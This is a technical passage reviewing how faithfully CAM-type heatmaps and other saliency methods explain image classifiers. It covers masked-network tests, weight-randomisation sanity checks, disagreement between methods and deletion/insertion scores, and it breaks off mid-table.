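The researchers made two test sets, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For the first, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another of the same class. The join is easy to see. For the second, they used ChatGPT and DALL·E 3 to generate pictures of one animal stacked on another of the same kind, then cropped each picture so that one animal lay mostly in the unseen strip.

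This test is demanding because the lower animal activates many of the same feature maps as the upper one. A method that highlights anything resembling the class will colour both animals.

For each image, they made a heatmap for the predicted class, enlarged it to the size of the image and calculated:

μ = ‖heatmap in the bottom 54 rows‖ / ‖whole heatmap‖

The double bars stand for the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A score of 0 means that the strip is blank. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score √(54/224), or 49 per cent, although the strip is only 24 per cent of the image, so the score is not the strip's share of the colour.

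These are the average scores on the first test set:

| Method | Score for the unseen strip |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% |

XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ average the gradients in more elaborate ways than Grad-CAM. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights whose heatmap, used as a mask on the image, gives the highest class score. Eigen-CAM, which doesn't use the class score, did about as badly as a heatmap of one uniform colour.

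Grad-CAM's score varied a lot from image to image, with a spread of 13.4 points around the average. On the generated pictures the score averaged 21.6 per cent, so the visible join in the first set can't be the main cause. The measure is also lenient because it counts only colour in the bottom 54 pixel rows, even though no cell in the bottom nine rows of the feature maps affects the output.

### How averaging colours an unseen cell

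Suppose a network has a single 2-by-2 feature map, and its class score does not depend on the bottom row but has a gradient of 1 in the top row. The gradient in the bottom row is then 0.

| Cell | Feature map | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to get a channel weight of 0.5 and multiplies the whole map by it. The bottom left cell gets 1.5, which makes it three quarters as bright as the top left one. If its value were 300 instead of 3, the class score would be the same, but this cell would be by far the brightest in the heatmap. HiResCAM multiplies each value by the gradient at the same cell, so the bottom left cell, where the gradient is 0, gets 0.

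Score-CAM and most of the other methods in the first table calculate their weights differently but still use one weight per feature map. In this example, any positive weight leaves the two cells in a 4 to 3 ratio. With hundreds of maps, the unwanted values may partly cancel out, but this is not guaranteed.

Averaging can also hide cells that affect the class score. If the gradient in the bottom row were -1, the bottom left cell would lower the class score by 3. But the average gradient would be 0, so Grad-CAM's heatmap would be blank.

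Neither error can occur at the last convolutional layer of a network with CAM's architecture, because the gradient is the same at every location of a feature map. Such a network also always uses the lower rows, because it averages all rows. The problem therefore concerns networks like VGG, which have separate weights for each location, and other networks when the user chooses an earlier target layer.

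### A theorem about untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM colours areas that a simple, untrained network cannot see. The network has one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero. Its other weights and the filter values are independent random draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero.

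If this network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is above zero at every cell unless the image patch behind the cell is completely black. This includes cells in the part of the image the network cannot see. The guaranteed minimum for the expected value rises with the patch's brightness.

The proof relies on Grad-CAM setting negative values to zero. Each channel weight is an average of random numbers centred on zero, so the weighted sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive. Setting the negative sums to zero leaves an average above zero. This calculation is the same whether or not the cell lies in the half that the network uses, so two equally bright patches, one seen and one unseen, have the same expected value.

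The theorem shows that Grad-CAM treats seen and unseen areas alike when the weights are random. It doesn't show that Grad-CAM favours unseen areas, since the expected value before removing negatives is zero everywhere. Trained weights are not random, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work in which some networks stay close to their starting weights. The experiment with the masked VGG is stronger evidence about networks that people use.

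### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin had identified the averaging error four years earlier, in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging step:

L(i,j) = max(0, Σ_k ∂S/∂A_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j))

They proved that the result is faithful for one kind of network, in which the last feature maps go directly into a single fully connected layer. There, each location of each map has its own weight w_k(i,j), and the class score is:

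S = Σ_k Σ_ij w_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j) + b

The gradient at each location is that location's weight. Before HiResCAM removes negative values, its value at each location is exactly what that location added to the class score, so all the values add up to the score minus the bias b.

The guarantee gives HiResCAM an advantage over Grad-CAM on only some networks. On networks with CAM's architecture, such as ResNet and DenseNet, HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. On VGG, it has no stronger guarantee than Grad-CAM. For their experiments, Draelos and Carin built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step.

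HiResCAM's perfect score on the masked VGG therefore comes from the mask, which makes the gradient zero in the bottom nine rows, and not from the guarantee. In the top five rows, HiResCAM could still overstate or understate a cell's contribution, because the later layers are not linear.

Draelos and Carin used photographs of 20 kinds of object to measure how far each heatmap was from the true contributions of the locations on the two rebuilt networks. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's was always 0, which follows from the proof and isn't a separate finding.

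They also showed 250 pairs of heatmaps to crowd workers without naming the methods. Grad-CAM's heatmaps often looked more plausible to the workers, although they were less faithful than HiResCAM's. For most classes, the workers found Grad-CAM's highlights larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused on the dog in 53 per cent of answers and HiResCAM in 26 per cent.

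The opposite can happen in medicine. Draelos and Carin give two examples from a network for detecting abnormalities in chest CT scans. In both, the abnormality was in the lungs. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might reject the network for a fault it didn't have.

### Later uses of cell-by-cell weighting

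Several newer methods keep HiResCAM's cell-by-cell product. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* explains that LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying, and Grad-CAM Elementwise sets negative products to zero before adding them up. Both still give 0 to a cell whose gradients are all 0, but they discard evidence against the class even where it cancels evidence for it. If one feature map adds 2 in a cell and another subtracts 2, HiResCAM shows 0 there and Grad-CAM Elementwise shows 2. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) combines cell-by-cell weights from several layers, mainly to locate small objects better.

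Grad-CAM's error isn't always visible. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) examines networks that classify malware from images made from program files. The Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps looked strikingly similar for two representative samples, and the researchers used only Grad-CAM from then on, though two samples are little evidence for that choice.

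In *Through the Static*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) used heatmaps to mask the less important parts of malware images, then retrained classifiers on the masked images. This worked better with HiResCAM than with Grad-CAM, which is evidence that HiResCAM's heatmaps were more useful for that purpose, though it doesn't directly test their faithfulness.

Some users apply HiResCAM to networks that its proof doesn't cover. *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses it to explain how Faster R-CNN, a system that finds and labels objects, detects animals in aerial photographs. The target layer is in the feature extractor, and much more than one fully connected layer lies between it and the class score, so the guarantee doesn't apply. HiResCAM may still be a reasonable choice there because it at least avoids the averaging.

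### Why HiResCAM left 61 per cent of the image blank

HiResCAM's heatmap for the masked network was wrong in a different way. It was blank from pixel row 89 to the bottom, which is 61 per cent of the image, although only 24 per cent is hidden from the network. Rows 89 to 170 can affect the class scores, but HiResCAM can never colour them in this network.

This happens because a feature-map cell can respond to pixels outside the area it covers. Cells in the fifth row can respond to pixels down to row 170, but enlarging the heatmap puts their colour around the 16 pixel rows they cover. Interpolation spreads the colour slightly further, until it fades out at row 88. A user might conclude that the network ignored an animal's legs in the middle of the photograph when it had used them. The experiment didn't measure how much rows 89 to 170 mattered. Pixels at the edge of the area that a cell depends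 on usually have little influence, so the heatmap may be nearly correct to leave part of this region blank.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, studied this mismatch in ordinary networks. They picked one feature-map cell at a time, changed the photograph in 500 small steps to push that cell's values towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. If the cell depended only on the pixels it covers, only those pixels would change.

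In a 101-layer ResNet, some cells depended mostly on a small area, such as a bear's ear, but others depended on the bear's whole body and the background. In the deeper of three face-recognition networks, cells in the top row of the feature maps depended on the centre of the face. Zhang and Günther conclude that CAM-type heatmaps are unreliable for deep networks. But their published maps of single cells come from only one photograph of each kind, so it isn't clear how often the displacement is this large.

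The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise warns that feature-map cells are not guaranteed to correspond to pixels in a simple way. One remedy, proposed in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020), is to enlarge the heatmap by spreading each cell's value over the image in a bell shape as wide as the area that typically influences the cell. On the masked network, this would spread some of HiResCAM's colour below row 88. But the method uses the same bell shape for every cell, so it can't capture the differences that Zhang and Günther found between cells.

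Another remedy is to build a network whose cells depend on separate blocks of pixels. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), a paper on systems that learn to act from images, describes the displacement as unavoidable in ordinary convolutional networks. It adds that a design that avoids the displacement by not sharing filters between positions learns less well.

### What other methods do with unseen pixels

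Methods that use only inputs and outputs don't have to match cells with pixels. If occlusion hides a square entirely within the unseen strip, the output doesn't change and the score is exactly 0. But the 64-pixel square mentioned earlier is too tall for the 54-pixel strip, so it always covers at least ten rows that the network can see. If the software gives each pixel the average drop for all the squares that cover it, drops caused by hiding those rows also count toward the scores of unseen pixels.

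The Shapley value of a region inside the unseen strip is exactly 0, because uncovering the region never changes the output. LIME's coefficient for such a superpixel should be close to 0, with some random variation between samples. Both methods give a single score to a region that crosses the edge of the strip, so its unseen part is coloured along with the rest. RISE gives unseen pixels roughly the average output over all masks rather than 0.

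In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) ran a similar test that included black-box methods. They arranged four photographs in a 2-by-2 grid and modified VGG-19 and ResNet-152 so that each photograph had its own final layers, with no connection to the other three. The top left and bottom right photographs showed the same class. A faithful heatmap for the top left photograph should leave the other three blank.

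Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class, which Rao and colleagues attribute to the averaging of gradients. LayerCAM didn't have this problem. Occlusion did well, with small errors where its patches crossed the border between photographs. RISE did poorly. Its heatmaps were accurate for about half the images, but its random masks made the rest noisy.

Rao and colleagues point out that a method can pass this test and still be wrong about the photograph the network did use. They add that failures matter in practice because some networks learn to rely on one fixed part of the image. Such a network would behave much like the masked VGG, even though no one planned it.

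RISE's result raises the question of whether an unseen pixel must score 0. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) discuss the requirement, called Sensitivity, that an input that never affects the output must score 0. Grad-CAM violates Sensitivity on the masked network. But Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that Sensitivity is too restrictive when scores must also add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for a fill image, because for some models only one explanation satisfies both requirements.

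In an example from their alternative framework, an input's score is the model's average output when that input keeps its value and the others vary. An irrelevant input then gets the model's overall average, much as it does with RISE. So a score above 0 for an irrelevant input isn't necessarily an error, as long as the user knows which value means "no effect".

This doesn't justify Grad-CAM's heatmaps, because in their example, and in RISE apart from sampling noise, an irrelevant input gets the same score whatever it contains. Replacing the lower animal in a test image with a plain wall leaves the masked network's class scores and the gradients at its last feature maps exactly the same. Grad-CAM's heatmap still changes, because the feature maps in the lower rows change. The difference between the two heatmaps therefore gives no information about the prediction.

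On this network, occlusion with a small square scores the unseen strip correctly using only the network's outputs, while Grad-CAM scores it incorrectly despite full access to feature maps and gradients. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients, but it correctly gives every unseen pixel a score of 0, because the gradient there is 0 at every stage between the fill image and the real one. Grad-CAM also computes correct gradients of 0 for every cell in the bottom nine rows, but it loses this information when it averages the gradients over each feature map.

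## Heatmaps from networks with randomised weights

The test on the masked VGG needed a specially trained network. Researchers can test heatmaps from an ordinary network by randomising its weights, which destroys what it has learned, and checking whether the heatmaps change. If the heatmap for a photo of a dog looks the same with random weights as with trained ones, it can't explain how the trained network recognised the dog.

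Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

One test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and moved towards the input until no trained weights remained. At each stage they made a new heatmap for the same image and compared it with the heatmap from the trained network. They also randomised each layer on its own while the rest of the network stayed trained.

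In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a second network on them. Large networks can memorise such labels. Theirs learned to give the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same heatmap for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the heatmap doesn't depend on any real connection between images and labels.

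The weight test used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with its weights randomised in 17 stages. It also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test used only these smaller networks.

They measured the similarity of two heatmaps with Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which the heatmaps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. They calculated it with and without the signs of the values. For ImageNet, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of two pictures, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

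### Grad-CAM passed and Guided Grad-CAM failed

Grad-CAM heatmaps and plain pixel gradients changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of pixel gradients, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM heatmap. The maps from these two methods hardly changed in the weight test, however many layers were randomised.

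In one example, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same picture for this network as for one with completely random weights. A radiologist couldn't have told from the crisp outline of the bones which network had been trained.

All of these methods use gradients from inside the network, so the access they need doesn't explain why some passed and others failed.

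Grad-CAM passed less clearly when measured by SSIM. On Inception v3, its scores stayed high, close to those of the two methods that failed. This may be because SSIM was calculated over windows of 5 by 5 pixels, and an enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap is so smooth that it varies little within a window.

Integrated Gradients also gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many stages of randomisation, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values and the pixels hadn't changed. The rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when signs were included. The heatmap still highlighted the bird, but no longer showed correctly which pixels raised the score and which lowered it.

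Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people can't judge these methods by eye. They showed that an edge detector, which uses no network and no training data, produces pictures very similar to some heatmaps.

### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Guided Backpropagation computes pixel gradients but sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. The resulting maps look much cleaner than plain gradient maps.

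Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what this change does in a random network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. Take a small patch y of the image. Write w_i for filter i and v_i for the weight that connects the filter's output at this patch to the class score. The plain gradient from this patch is:

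Σ_i v_i · w_i, over all filters with w_i · y > 0

The sum includes only filters that respond to the patch, so each one resembles the patch a little. With random weights, about half of the v_i are negative, so the resemblances cancel out and leave noise.

Guided Backpropagation replaces v_i with max(0, v_i). The terms no longer cancel, and the remaining filters share a resemblance to the patch. With enough filters, the sum is close to a scaled copy of the patch, and all the patches together reproduce the image, whatever the class. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

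The proof is for random weights, but a trained VGG-16 behaved similarly. For a photograph of a tabby cat, Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map for every class tested, while the plain gradients differed greatly between classes.

### Randomising only the classifier

*SVD-Fusion CAM* repeated the weight test in 2026 with newer CAM-type methods. Its network classifies brain scans as one of three tumour types or "no tumour", and was right on 97.9 per cent of test images. The researchers first randomised only the classifier head, which turns the last feature maps into class outputs. They used 60 scans and five sets of random weights.

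The table compares the results with those of a localisation test on 859 scans, which counts how often the trained network's heatmap has its highest point inside the tumour.

| Method | Rank correlation after randomising the head | Highest point inside the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 12.2% |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 30.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 23.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 7.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 19.9% |
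| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 25.4% |

The correlations are absolute values, so even unrelated heatmaps would score above zero. This network's last feature maps have 64 cells each, and two sets of 64 independent random values would score about 0.1 on average. Smooth heatmaps would score higher, because neighbouring cells have similar values. Grad-CAM's score of 0.330 therefore shows only a weak relation to the original heatmap, and is clearer evidence of a pass than the 2018 results.

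LayerCAM's heatmap barely changed, yet LayerCAM was the best existing method at pointing to the tumour. Only the paper's new method did better, with 43.3 per cent. On everyday photographs, LayerCAM pointed to the object 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 89.0 per cent for Grad-CAM. The researchers note that LayerCAM is designed to use earlier layers, but they ran all the existing methods on the deepest one.

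### Eigen-CAM ignores the class score

Eigen-CAM treats each cell in the feature maps as a list of numbers, one per map, and finds the combination of maps that captures the most variation between cells (the first principal component). The heatmap shows how strongly each cell matches this combination.

Eigen-CAM's calculation doesn't use the class score, so it gives every class the same heatmap. Randomising the head can't change the heatmap either, because it leaves the feature maps unchanged, so the correlation is exactly 1. When the researchers also randomised some of the convolutional layers, the feature maps changed and the correlation fell to 0.539.

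Eigen-CAM can still show where a network's feature maps are most active, which may interest a developer, but not why the network predicted one type of tumour rather than another.

### Why LayerCAM barely changes

LayerCAM does use the class score, but it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying cell by cell. A simple calculation suggests why the result depends so little on the classifier.

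Suppose a network has 1,000 feature maps, averages each of them and feeds the averages to one linear layer with random weights. The weights have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One cell has the value 1 in 600 of the maps and 0 in the rest, and another cell has the value 1 in only 300. Ignoring the constant 1/Z, the sums for the two cells are:

| Method | Cell active in 600 maps | Cell active in 300 maps |
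|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 239, give or take 14 | 120, give or take 10 |
| Grad-CAM, before removing negatives | 0, give or take 24 | 0, give or take 17 |

With LayerCAM, the average weight after removing negatives is about 0.4, so each cell gets roughly 0.4 times its total activation, and the heatmap is close to a plain sum of the feature maps. The first cell is about twice as bright as the second for almost any set of random weights. Grad-CAM keeps the negative weights, which cancel the positive ones on average, so either cell may be brighter.

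This explains the heatmap from the random classifier. The correlation reached 0.920, so the heatmap from the trained classifier must look much the same. Training the classifier therefore had little effect on where LayerCAM put the colour. The example is simpler than the real network, which uses the Swish activation function instead of ReLU, so its feature maps can contain negative values.

Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients before averaging, which probably contributes to its 0.683. Its average gives some locations more weight than others so that several objects of the same class can all show up. XGrad-CAM weights the gradients by each location's share of the feature map's total activation, which assumes that activations aren't negative. With Swish, the total can be close to zero, and dividing by it gives unstable weights, so XGrad-CAM's 0.487 may not apply to networks with ReLU.

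LayerCAM may locate tumours well because many filters respond to a tumour, however the classifier uses their responses. A faithfulness test didn't reveal the problem either. The researchers restored the pixels of 180 scans in the order given by each heatmap and averaged the network's output for the class over the course of the restoration. LayerCAM scored 0.806 and Grad-CAM 0.823. Restoring the most active parts of a scan first probably brings back the tumour early, so a heatmap can score well even if it barely depends on the classifier.

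### When the object is the only thing in the picture

A heatmap can also stay the same after the weights are randomised without the explanation method being at fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. A random network may respond to the digit too, so the correct heatmap could look similar before and after training. Many ImageNet photographs likewise have one object in the middle.

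They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random one would respond to. In one task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that each had learned to name.

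These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. The practical problem remains, because its map of an ordinary photograph or X-ray may still look the same for a trained and an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion holds for such images but is too broad as a judgement of the method.

The objection could apply to LayerCAM as well. If a tumour is the most striking thing in a scan, a heatmap of total activation may happen to be nearly right. Scans that contain both a tumour and another striking but irrelevant feature would be a harder test.

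### Noise scores well, and strong activations survive

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that two kinds of test rank explanation methods differently. They covered the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better in this test than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than they do in tests that randomise the network's weights.

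They give two reasons why the randomisation test may be unfair. One is that it favours noisy heatmaps. SSIM is low when two heatmaps vary independently of each other, so a method that draws random dots gets an almost perfect score. Plain gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which may explain part of their good result.

The other reason is that randomising the top of a network doesn't erase everything below it. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful heatmap should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. According to Binder and colleagues' theorem, if one group of inputs to a neuron is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group contributes more under random weights at most about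 3 per cent of the time.

ResNets change even less, because their skip connections carry values past the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should also stay similar.

Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should depend on the model's parameters, but they recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank methods that pass. *SVD-Fusion CAM* follows this advice for its more heavily randomised networks, where the differences between most methods were smaller than the variation between random draws.

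LayerCAM's 0.920 is still a fault, even if activations survive the randomisation. In the example with 1,000 feature maps, Grad-CAM's sums are proportional to each cell's actual contribution to the class score, and they change completely with the weights, so a faithful heatmap would have to change too.

### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix these problems in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One new version of the test randomises the network from the input upwards. It also averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly altered copies of an image before comparing them, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. The averaging made gradient-based methods look worse but barely affected Guided Backpropagation.

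The other version doesn't compare heatmaps location by location. It measures how evenly a heatmap's values are spread over their range, a quantity called entropy, before and after randomising the whole network:

score = (entropy after - entropy before) / entropy before

Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to give a more disordered heatmap for a network with randomised weights, so a higher score is better. Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients on this measure, the reverse of the 2018 result. In some settings, Grad-CAM ranked slightly below heatmaps made of random numbers.

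Grad-CAM's low rank may reflect the measure more than the method. When the network's weights are random, Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place without producing a more disordered heatmap, because it still sets negative cells to zero and smoothly enlarges the rest.

The heatmaps from all ten methods they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least somewhat after randomisation, so every method passes if any change is enough. There is no agreed threshold for how much change is needed, so the test is most convincing in extreme cases such as Eigen-CAM's 1.000. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests from 0 to 1, and the original and both repaired versions scored between about 0.5 and 0.75.

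### What a pass leaves open

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the weight test as a necessary condition for any explanation method, but it isn't a sufficient one. A program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw meaningless dots. The dots would change whenever the weights changed, so the program would pass.

The randomisation test also fails to detect Grad-CAM's averaging error. Grad-CAM's heatmap changes when the weights are random, but with trained weights it still coloured the strip that the masked VGG had no access to. LayerCAM avoids this error, yet its heatmap hardly changed when the classifier was random. Someone who ran only the randomisation test or only the masking test would miss a serious fault in one of the methods.

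Eigen-CAM is model-specific in the access it requires, because it needs a network's feature maps. But if two hospitals used the same convolutional layers with different classifiers, Eigen-CAM would produce the same heatmap for both, even if the classifiers disagreed about the scan. Occlusion needs only the networks' outputs, yet it could show that the two networks relied on different parts of the scan.

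## One network explained by several methods

Grad-CAM and LIME measure different things, so if Grad-CAM highlights a dog's face and LIME highlights its body, both heatmaps can be correct. One of them could also be wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show that.

### Grad-CAM compared with occlusion

In their original paper, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion, a black-box method. They used occlusion as the reference for faithfulness because it directly measures how hiding part of an image changes the network's score. For 2,510 photographs from PASCAL, a standard collection of everyday scenes, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's heatmap and the occlusion map.

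| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

c-MWP is a rival method that uses probabilities to trace a prediction back through the network. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods. It did come closest to occlusion, apart from its own variant, but 0.254 is still weak agreement on a scale where unrelated heatmaps score about 0.

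Grad-CAM's lead over CAM in correlation probably comes from the change of network or the removal of negative values, rather than from a better way of weighting feature maps. CAM needs a rebuilt VGG, and on that network the two methods give the same heatmap except for the negative values, which Grad-CAM removes.

Two methods can also have a low rank correlation even when they agree about the most important regions. Suppose they rank 100 regions of an image, with the same ten at the top in the same order and the other 90 ranked at random. The rank correlation is 1 - 6Σd²/(n³ - n), where n is the number of regions and d is the difference between a region's two ranks. The 90 unimportant regions add about 121,000 to Σd², which lowers the correlation to 0.27. An average of 0.254 could therefore mean strong agreement about a few regions or weak agreement everywhere. The smoothness of the maps may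 also affect correlations. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* suggests this for Grad-CAM, because enlarging a coarse grid gives similar values to large areas.

The reference map also depends on the size of the occluding square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 pixels based on appearance, as a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Occlusion can also miss duplicated evidence, such as the two dogs mentioned earlier. A Grad-CAM heatmap that correctly highlights both dogs will then correlate poorly with the occlusion map.

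### Comparisons across the two labels

*A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods* (Devireddy, 2025) applied two methods labelled model-agnostic, LIME and SHAP, and two labelled model-specific, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, to a ResNet50, using images of seven kinds of animal. For the dogs, LIME and SHAP highlighted the whole body, while Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the eyes and nose. For the birds, LIME and SHAP again spread importance over the body, while Grad-CAM highlighted the head and beak. For a ladybird, LIME and SHAP highlighted the spotted red shell, and Grad-CAM highlighted the upper half of the insect.

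Devireddy compared the heatmaps by eye, taking the shell heatmaps as confirmation that colour and pattern were crucial to the network and the Grad-CAM heatmap as suggesting that the antennae and head were the main cues. Both claims could be true, but the heatmaps alone can't establish either. Hiding the head and the shell in turn would have been a more direct test. Devireddy also took the fine feather patterns from Guided Backpropagation as a sign that the network depends on texture, although that method can reproduce such detail even for an untrained network.

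In *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations could help find wrong predictions. They combined six networks to tell two species of malaria parasite apart in images of blood smears, and explained each prediction with Grad-CAM, LIME and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs a network's internal values. They counted a method as supporting a prediction if the top quarter of its heatmap sufficiently overlapped the box annotators had drawn around the parasite. Predictions were right 73.8 per cent of the time when no method supported them and 89.5 per cent when all three did. This suggests that the system does better when heatmaps overlap the parasite, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps are faithful. A clinic also couldn't use this check on a new smear unless someone marked the parasites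 first.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all of them thought the raw values from different methods couldn't be compared, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

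Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these habits. One, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If LIME and SHAP each list five superpixels and three are on both lists, their feature agreement is 0.6.

Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between LIME and Kernel SHAP on a ResNet-18. Both methods hide superpixels in an image and fit a formula to the network's outputs, so their close agreement is unsurprising. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, although both use gradients. Krishna and colleagues calculated the first correlation over superpixels and the second over single pixels, which may explain some of the difference. They didn't test Grad-CAM.

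Their results on tabular data were clearer. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradient-times-input, which multiplies each gradient by the input value. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. A linear model suggests why. For a feature with value x and weight w, plain gradients and SmoothGrad give the score w, while gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients with a fill of zero give x · w. The score w measures how sensitive the model is to a change in the feature, and x · w measures how much the feature's value adds to the output. A feature can therefore rank high on one and low on the other without any error in the methods.

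Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how to resolve the conflict. In 86 per cent of the answers, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, by an adjustable amount. This may spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still all be wrong. The training also changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain a network already in use.

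### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers often try to settle such disagreements with two scores that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE. The deletion test removes an image's pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the heatmap, and records the network's output after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these outputs, which is roughly the average output. A low score is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts from an image made only of the fill value and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

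The three-region model from earlier outputs 0.9 if region A or region B is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Region C has no effect. The scores below are plain averages of the four outputs.

| Order in the heatmap | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7 |
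| C, A, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 |

To score well on deletion, a heatmap must rank both A and B highly, because the output falls only when both are gone. Either region alone provides enough evidence to raise the output on insertion, so a heatmap scores well if it ranks one of them first. The order A, C, B therefore gets the best possible insertion score, even though it ranks the irrelevant region C above B.

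Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, used both scores to check whether their network relied on the signing hand. They tested 200 images with a blurred fill.

| Order of pixels | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
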